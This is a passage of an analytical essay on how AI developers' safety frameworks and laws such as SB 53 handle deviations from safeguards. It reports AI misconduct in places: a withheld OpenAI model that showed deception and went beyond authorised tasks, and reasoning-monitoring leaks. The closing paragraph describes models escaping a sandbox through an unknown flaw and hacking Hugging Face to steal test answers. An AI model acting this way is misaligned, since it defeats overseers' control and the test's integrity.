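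A reply in the same journal, *Placebo Statutes?*, distinguishes two possible causes. Companies' lawyers may have ignored the letter or spirit of the rules, or the SEC may have written the rules too unclearly. Better drafting would help with the second, but neither it nor better lawyers would have caught the 70 cases while companies remained free to weaken their codes. Rodrigues and Stegemoller therefore proposed dropping the waiver rule and requiring a company to disclose immediately any transaction in which a top executive has a personal interest, whatever its code says.

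### Deviation records in safety-critical software

Shareholder reports also suggest which provisions should be compulsory. For each provision, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues divided the number of specific explanations by the number of missing explanations. When this ratio is high, companies are often departing from the provision for good reasons. The ratio was below one for three of the eight provisions, and companies already complied with two of those three in at least 95 per cent of cases. The researchers suggested that little would be lost by making these two compulsory.

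Engineers who write rules for safety-critical software make that choice in advance. MISRA C is a set of guidelines for programming in C, a language common in cars, medical devices and other equipment. It began in the British motor industry in the 1990s. C lets programmers write instructions whose effect is unpredictable, and the guidelines steer them away from these. Since 2012, the guidelines have been divided into three categories:

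| Category | Example from the 2012 edition | What a programmer must do to depart |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Do not read a local variable before giving it a value | No departure allowed |
| Required | A function must not call itself | Record a formal deviation and get it approved |
| Advisory | Avoid the "goto" instruction, which jumps to another part of the program | Follow the guideline where practicable; no formal deviation needed |

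A project can move a guideline into a stricter category or drop an advisory guideline, but it can't downgrade a required one. The programmer's convenience is not an acceptable reason for a deviation.

Allowing some deviations can be good for safety. The software researchers Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen pointed out in a 2008 study of the MISRA rules that any change to a program may introduce a fault. Rewriting a well-tested function to satisfy a rule that has little to do with faults could therefore make the software less safe.

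The record for a deviation has to be much more specific than a typical explanation in an annual report. Take an invented supplier of brake controllers, whose software looks up fault codes in a branching list. The simplest way to search the list is with a function that calls itself at each branch. The rule against this exists because every call takes up some memory until it finishes, and a function that keeps calling itself can use up the memory and crash the controller. The supplier's record might read as follows:

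| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Required rule: a function must not call itself |
| Location | The fault-code search function, version 4.2 only |
| Reason | The version without self-calls is longer, and reviewers found it harder to check |
| Risk | The controller runs out of memory while the vehicle is moving |
| Limit | The list is fixed and six levels deep; each call uses 48 bytes, so the search needs at most 6 × 48 = 288 bytes; 1,024 are free |
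| Precaution | A counter stops the search if it tries to go past the sixth level |
| Evidence | Test results for every fault code and for a deliberately corrupted list |
| Approval | The project's safety engineer, who did not write the function |
| Review | Before any change to the list or the controller's memory |

Another engineer can check almost every line of the record. If someone later adds levels to the list, the limit in the record shows that the old approval no longer applies. A record that said only that the project team considered self-calls appropriate would be no more useful than Reuters' explanation.

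The supplier decides on the deviation, but its customer, the car maker, normally sees the result. Under MISRA's compliance guidance, a supplier that claims compliance gives the car maker a summary of which guidelines it followed and where it deviated, supported by the records. The car maker's engineers can query a record or refuse the controller before anyone drives the car. MISRA does not certify software itself, so much depends on how carefully the car maker reads these documents. Drivers and pedestrians never see the records, but they can benefit from them because the car maker has the competence to assess them and the power to refuse the controller.

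This approach works well in the example because the list is fixed and the memory is known, so the supplier can calculate the worst case. An AI developer that leaves out a safeguard can record where and why it did so and who approved it, but it can seldom state the limit as a figure, as the supplier does with 288 bytes.

### Excluded controls under ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations that want to record what they have left out can use an AI-specific standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, whether they build AI systems or only use them. It is a management-system standard. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that such standards govern how an organisation runs its processes overall, with risk management as only one component.

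An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, a system's effects on people, and what users are told. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses the controls it needs, and compares its choice with the annex. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The organisation must do the risk assessment even if it excludes some controls.

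Many exclusions will be harmless. A hospital that buys appointment-scheduling software and trains no models has little use for a control on how developers acquire training data. But if the company that built the software excluded the same control because its engineers were short of time, patients might suffer from a poorly trained system. Both statements could contain the entry "not applicable", so the reader needs the justification and enough knowledge of the organisation to test it.

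The statement's readers are the organisation's managers, its internal auditors and, if it wants a certificate, the outside auditors it hires. The outside auditors can question an exclusion and withhold the certificate, so they have more power than most readers of a corporate explanation. But the organisation chooses and pays them, and they check whether it has a sound process for managing risk, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

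The standard does not require the organisation to publish its statement. A large customer may be able to get a copy, usually in confidence, by asking before it signs a contract. The public generally sees only the certificate, which gives no reasons for any exclusion. This arrangement is closer to a private audit than to comply or explain, because the readers who could object to an exclusion may never learn of it.

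### Deciding that a rule does not apply

The EU's AI Act goes further and lets companies decide for themselves whether some of their systems are high-risk. The Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. Providers of these systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market under their own name) must meet requirements such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. But under Article 6, a provider may conclude that its listed system isn't high-risk, and then most of these requirements no longer apply.

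The provider has to show that the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It can rely on any of four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares for an assessment someone else will make. The provider cannot rely on any of these grounds if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or behaviour.

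A recruitment program that converts every applicant's CV into the same layout performs a narrow procedural task. One that scores applicants on how well they are likely to do the job is profiling them, so it stays high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice. A program that picks out "relevant" passages for the manager to read is a less clear case. Its provider might call that preparation, but an applicant could reasonably disagree if the program left out their best experience.

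No authority has to approve the provider's conclusion that a system is not high-risk before the system goes on sale. The provider must first document its assessment, and must give it to national authorities if they ask. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database, stating the ground it relies on and briefly summarizing its reasons. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can read. If an authority finds that the system is high-risk, it can order the provider to comply, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

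In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for these systems as part of a package to reduce paperwork. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and produce it on request. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that removing the duty to register would give providers an incentive to claim the exception without good grounds. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the duty in the amendments they agreed in May 2026. The same amendments postponed the requirements for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how providers will use the exception or how good their reasons will be.

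Keeping the register matters because an authority can't easily request an assessment for a system it doesn't know about. The published summary is too short to prove that a provider is right, and a rejected job applicant may not know which program screened their CV. But an authority could search the register for every recruitment tool whose provider calls it preparatory, then request the full assessments for the most widely used tools first.

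## Deviation clauses in AI developers' own safety frameworks

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so they choose the requirements, the exceptions and the procedure for using those exceptions. By contrast, a company that decides its recruitment software is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act has to apply conditions that legislators wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause and committed to publishing its safeguards and reporting significant departures from them.

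### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. A group of the company's safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

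OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also announced that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, subject to four conditions, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

| Condition | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed | By testing the rival's model, though much of the monitoring behind it would be invisible from outside |
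| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | By reading the announcement |
| OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | By estimating how many attackers would succeed with OpenAI's model who would have failed with the rival's |
| OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's | By comparing the two companies' safeguards |

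The public acknowledgement is the only condition outsiders can easily observe. OpenAI judges the other three itself. The announcement mentions no outside body that must agree and no date for restoring the original safeguards.

The last condition is weak because it depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival's filter stops 40 of every 100 dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own filter from stopping 95 to stopping 50 and still be more protective. The main limit therefore has to be the condition on overall risk, but a company can meet that condition honestly while making the problem harder to fix.

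Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 0.1 per cent when every developer has strong safeguards. One company drops its safeguards, and the chance rises to 1 per cent. A second company follows, and the chance rises only to 1.1 per cent, because most people who wanted an unguarded model already had one. The second company can truthfully say that it added little risk. But if the first company then restores its safeguards, the chance falls only to about 1 per cent, because the second company's model is still available. Neither company can reduce the risk much alone, but together they could return it to 0.1 per cent. Requiring a company to restore its safeguards as soon as its rival does would remove much of this problem.

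OpenAI does not seem to have published the acknowledgement that it would owe the public if it used the clause.

### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of safeguards that models would need as they became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

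Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception for an extreme emergency. The example it gave was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, when AI could help with the defence. Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a much wider exception. It could consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation, but the exception did not require it to consult any government first. OpenAI's clause,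 published six months later, uses the same marginal-risk reasoning and adds the promise to stay more protective than the other developer.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the general promise to pause. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The policy says the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

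The safeguards Anthropic recommends for developers can be much stronger than those it plans for itself. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. This would probably mean security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. The policy is therefore a standing disclosure that Anthropic may do less than it believes developers should.

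Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
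| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if a competitor was reckless. It now has to delay only if it has evidence that its competitors are either far behind or careful. If three competitors had highly capable models and one of them was careless, Anthropic would not be committed to any delay. The policy also lets Anthropic go ahead when it is uncertain about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is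 in.

Anthropic added a sentence in April 2026 to make clear that it could still pause voluntarily whenever it thought a pause appropriate.

### Keeping to the safeguards or reporting the change

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that describes its safeguards. Its policy says the company will then follow the practices it has described or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later risk report. The company should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this condition does not apply to temporary changes.

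This duty is weaker than that of the hypothetical brake-controller supplier, which has to record a specific reason and get an independent engineer's approval. Anthropic does not need a specific reason to depart from its description, and nobody outside the company has to agree. The next report must discuss how the change affected overall risk, not just list it, but Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy.

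The report may also come late. It covers events up to a cut-off date that can be 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so Anthropic could change a safeguard just after the cut-off and not report it for about seven months. The policy requires faster publication about certain new models. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy has no similar deadline for reporting that the company has switched off a safeguard.

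Anthropic makes a firmer promise on biological weapons. It says it will maintain or improve its current protections, including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) at least as robust as its original ones.

Anthropic sets out its plans for new safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as containing public goals rather than hard commitments. The company promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it, and each risk report must cover changed and missed goals. If Anthropic missed a goal, it would only have to report the failure, whereas a defence contractor that missed the deadline in its plan of action could lose its conditional status.

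The roadmap can still commit the company to specific goals. One goal was to find ways past its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the results of bounties it had run since April. Researchers could dispute the comparison, but they would at least know what Anthropic had promised and when it was due.

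### Approval for a case that rests on marginal risk

Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a risk report. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

Anthropic may argue for proceeding on the grounds that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk. If it relies partly on this argument and finds that the risk from such systems across the industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in the report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

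These approvals give people who do not run the company day to day a chance to refuse. NASA's launch constraint lacked this protection because Mulloy could both impose and waive it himself. But Anthropic's directors and trustees are still part of the company's own governance, and the policy does not specify who decides when marginal risk has played a major role. An executive who described the absolute risk as low would not need their approval.

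The report of August 2026 did rate the absolute risks as low, so Anthropic has probably not had to use the procedure yet.

### The lapses Anthropic admitted in 2024

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the first version. Its policy page gives the results, including four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026).

| What Anthropic had done | What it did about it |
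|---|---|
| Finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| Replaced the tasks specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy | Resolved the ambiguity about whether it had to |
| Left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as allowing several attempts, out of some tests | Began tracking these gaps systematically |
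| Ran tests in one area that it had not explicitly designed around the required sixfold safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |

Anthropic said that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. It also explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of more thoroughly. But in two of the four cases, it loosened the requirement in the same update that disclosed the shortfall. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic gave its reasons. Still, Anthropic had missed the requirements itself, and it did not need anyone else to agree that they were flawed.

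### Eleven months without the biological filters

The August 2026 risk report disclosed a much more serious problem. Anthropic introduced blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

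The cause was a software flag, meant for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were meant for. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms that involved testing the models' defences.

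After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now thought other gaps of this kind were more likely to exist. It also raised its assessment of the risk at the time of its February report, which had not considered these platforms, from very low to low.

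In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

Another disclosure concerned a training fault that let the reward process see a model's private reasoning. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes that reasoning less useful for detecting bad behaviour. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes estimates that the fault affected 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed almost all such leaks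 and then found more.

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have decided to run the contractor platforms without filters. A duty to report deviations can't work until someone notices them, and here the flag that removed the safeguard had also removed the record. Many states have the same trouble with ICAO because they have no effective procedure for finding where their rules differ from its standards. After Anthropic found the gap, it took about four months to publish it, within the time its policy allows.

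thezvi began as a sceptic of risk reports and changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed so much that it did not have to. Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. As of August, The Next Web reported, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument for its 2026 policy is that the risk to the public depends on all the leading developers, so one company that pauses may not reduce it much. If careful companies stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will soon have the most advanced models, and the careful ones will lose their influence and their ability to do safety research on those models. On this view, a promise to pause regardless of what others do could leave people less safe.

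The argument is strongest for a company in the middle of the pack. The leading company affects how fast the others move. thezvi lists several ways Anthropic does this, most of which the risk report acknowledges: competitors train on its models' answers, its research spreads, and its success attracts investment. He adds that rivals push harder when they are behind. If the leader paused, some of that pressure would ease. The policy partly accounts for this by committing Anthropic to a delay when it has a clear lead, but only if no competitor will soon catch up.

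Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in advance, even though the 2024 exception would already have let it lower its safeguards if a careless competitor appeared. Its defenders can fairly argue that a company should change such a rule openly and early rather than during a crisis, but this doesn't explain why the new rule had to cover so many more situations than the old exception.

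A separate argument is that hard commitments distort the judgements they depend on. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. The company may describe the risk more honestly if describing it is all it has to do. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in early February 2026, while the older policy still applied. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous version.

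Even with the consequence removed, some incentive to set lenient thresholds remains. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web, the August report said that Anthropic's models might give significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, but it also meant that Anthropic did not have to treat the threshold as crossed.

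thezvi expects more of this. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks that Anthropic or another leading developer will change the threshold or find a way round it. He also expects these companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. He wants them to honour thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because the value of agreeing on a response in advance is that nobody has to be persuaded at the time.

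Critics of the 2026 policy object that a report of high risk would not stop a release, and they are right about the text. Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and in some cases the board and the trust must agree. But outside the competitor scenarios, no level of risk obliges the company to stop. The policy has no equivalent of the 63 security requirements that a defence contractor may never defer.

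### The automated-research threshold

The policy's first serious test came in November 2026 and concerned its threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The second condition is more demanding than it sounds because AI progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

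Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. The July change excluded cases in which AI sped up research dramatically but only offset a slowdown from other causes. In August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its most concrete tests could no longer show whether the speed had doubled. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the risk report as saying that these tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

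METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the progress it expected, not on observations of current models. A document from the day before the filing said that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

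The distinction could affect whether Anthropic has to delay. Its promise for a company in the lead applies if it has, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. After the filing, Anthropic would find it hard to deny that such a model might be close, but it could easily say that it lacked clear evidence about OpenAI or Google.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that staff had used the delay to find and fix more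 than 18,000 security issues. Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

The critics' prediction therefore looks too strong in Anthropic's case, since the company held back when its policy did not clearly require it to. But in the same essay, Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of that. It can also shorten the wait at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

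### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI gave a clearer example of restraint in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. Axios reported that in August OpenAI was already slowing the release of an earlier Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

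OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra because Anthropic was competing closely with it. OpenAI could have redefined the standard, or released the model and disclosed its faults. It held the model back instead, which protected the public better than any disclosure could have.

The episode is weaker evidence about OpenAI's published commitments. The April 2025 framework did not track deception as a separate category, and it listed related problems, such as deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards, only as research areas. The standard that stopped the release may therefore have been unpublished, in which case outsiders could not have complained if OpenAI had quietly lowered it. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November, so holding to the standard did not keep the company out of the market for long. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would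 do the same if it meant a year's delay.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' frameworks account for competition in different ways. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. This approach resembles Anthropic's separation of its plans from its recommendations, but Google DeepMind took it a year earlier and with much less public argument.

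Meta's February 2025 framework includes marginal risk in the threshold itself, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already gives the same help, Meta's model may not cross the threshold, and Meta would then have no deviation to disclose. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards if it did so for the same reason.

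xAI's framework of August 2025 is more definite on one point. It requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons. Anyone with a suitable set of requests could test that, so a departure would be much easier to detect than a departure from "sufficiently minimise". The number is lenient, however. If a model answered exactly one in 20, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

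Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in December 2025. Anthropic's came first with only about a third of the possible marks, and that was before the company dropped its promise to pause. Even the best of these frameworks left a great deal unspecified, so developers did not need deviation clauses in the many areas where they had made no commitment.

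## Laws that bind developers to frameworks they can rewrite

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The state can now penalise a company for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. But each company still writes its own framework and can change it without anyone's permission, so it can lawfully drop a safeguard by removing it from the framework.

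### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, broadly defined as risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

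The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law sets no threshold of its own and requires no particular safeguard, so a company whose framework describes a weak filter complies by running one.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and nobody has to approve the justification or find it convincing.

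The 30-day period for publishing a change appears to start when the change is made. A developer could therefore loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 2 March, and leave the old text on its website until the end of the month. Under ICAO's timetable, by contrast, states give notice of their differences before a new standard applies.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework, which it can do in a system card. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

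Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put OpenAI's value at $730 billion. For a company of that value, a $1 million fine is roughly equivalent to a $1 fine for a household worth $730,000. The penalty section provides only for monetary penalties and doesn't mention ordering a company to restore a missing safeguard.

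### Disclosed but not amended

Suppose the invented company that left its biological-weapons filter off its service for programmers were a large developer in California, and its framework promised the filter on every service. Its legal position would depend on what it wrote and where.

| What the company does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the filter and states that it is following its framework | Failure to comply, and a false statement unless it was reasonable and in good faith |
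| Leaves out the filter and explains this in the system card, but does not change the framework | Probably still a failure to comply |
| Changes the framework first, and publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | Lawful |
| Uses an exception that was already in the framework, and meets its conditions | Lawful |

The same dangerous requests reach the model in every row.

Only the second row is uncertain, and no court seems to have ruled on it. The text favours treating it as a violation, because SB 53 lists failing to comply with the framework separately from making a false statement, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. A company that truthfully reports a departure from its framework has still failed to comply with it.

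Unlike a paragraph deep in a system card, an amendment to the framework helps readers by changing the document they would check first, showing that the new rule also applies to later models, and requiring the company to acknowledge that it changed its mind. A developer could still reply that its system card told the public everything an amendment would have. The attorney general might accept that in practice, since a candid company may look like a poor target and the penalty depends on severity.

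### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" framework

A dispute of roughly this kind arose within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time at any launch. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

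The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said in a complaint that OpenAI did not appear to have put some of those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required protections against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group assumed that this framework was then OpenAI's binding framework under SB 53.

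OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company said it had clarified its intention in the system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had shown no such autonomy and that its internal safety advisers agreed.

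Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, reports that outside commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

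OpenAI has admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, which weakens its defence. It was unsure whether the model had reached High in cybersecurity and cautiously assumed that it had. But it was also unsure about autonomy, and there it assumed the model fell short, which let it release the model without the extra safeguards.

OpenAI did not depart from the framework if its wording supports the company's reading. Otherwise, OpenAI disclosed a departure in the system card without amending the framework. The company could have avoided the argument by rewriting the disputed sentence before the launch and publishing its reason. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

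Google had a similar dispute that month. Its framework commits it to new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a puzzle benchmark, against 31.1 per cent for the model it was supposedly built on. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations covered the update, then added that it had carried out further evaluations. A company that interprets its own framework can often avoid both amending it and admitting a departure from it, and no independent body decides whether the interpretation is right before the model is released.

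### Why companies keep two documents

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for legal purposes. It is now the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

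OpenAI has some practical reasons for this. Its voluntary framework defines catastrophic risk differently from the laws and, unlike them, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. A company that operates in several jurisdictions may also want one document that lawyers can match to the statutes and another its safety staff can revise as they learn.

Anthropic had made the same separation before SB 53 took effect, with the Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal document and the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. According to Gallagher, the compliance document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The general promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February was in the voluntary policy, which it had kept outside the law's scope.

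The separation is defensible because, if every ambitious promise exposed a company to penalties, its lawyers would advise it to promise less, and the public might lose the more detailed document as well. But the separation tends to put the promises most worth enforcing in the document that the state can't easily enforce.

Companies may not be able to keep their voluntary policies legally separate from their binding frameworks. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could meet that definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself and the Preparedness Framework as together setting out the company's practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI has made parts of the voluntary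 Preparedness Framework binding.

The ban on false statements covers misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, not just in the compliance document. Anthropic could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, but it probably would not if it departed from the policy and honestly reported doing so.

### Whether a model had become "Critical"

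The difference between the two documents became important in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from an environment meant to be isolated. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

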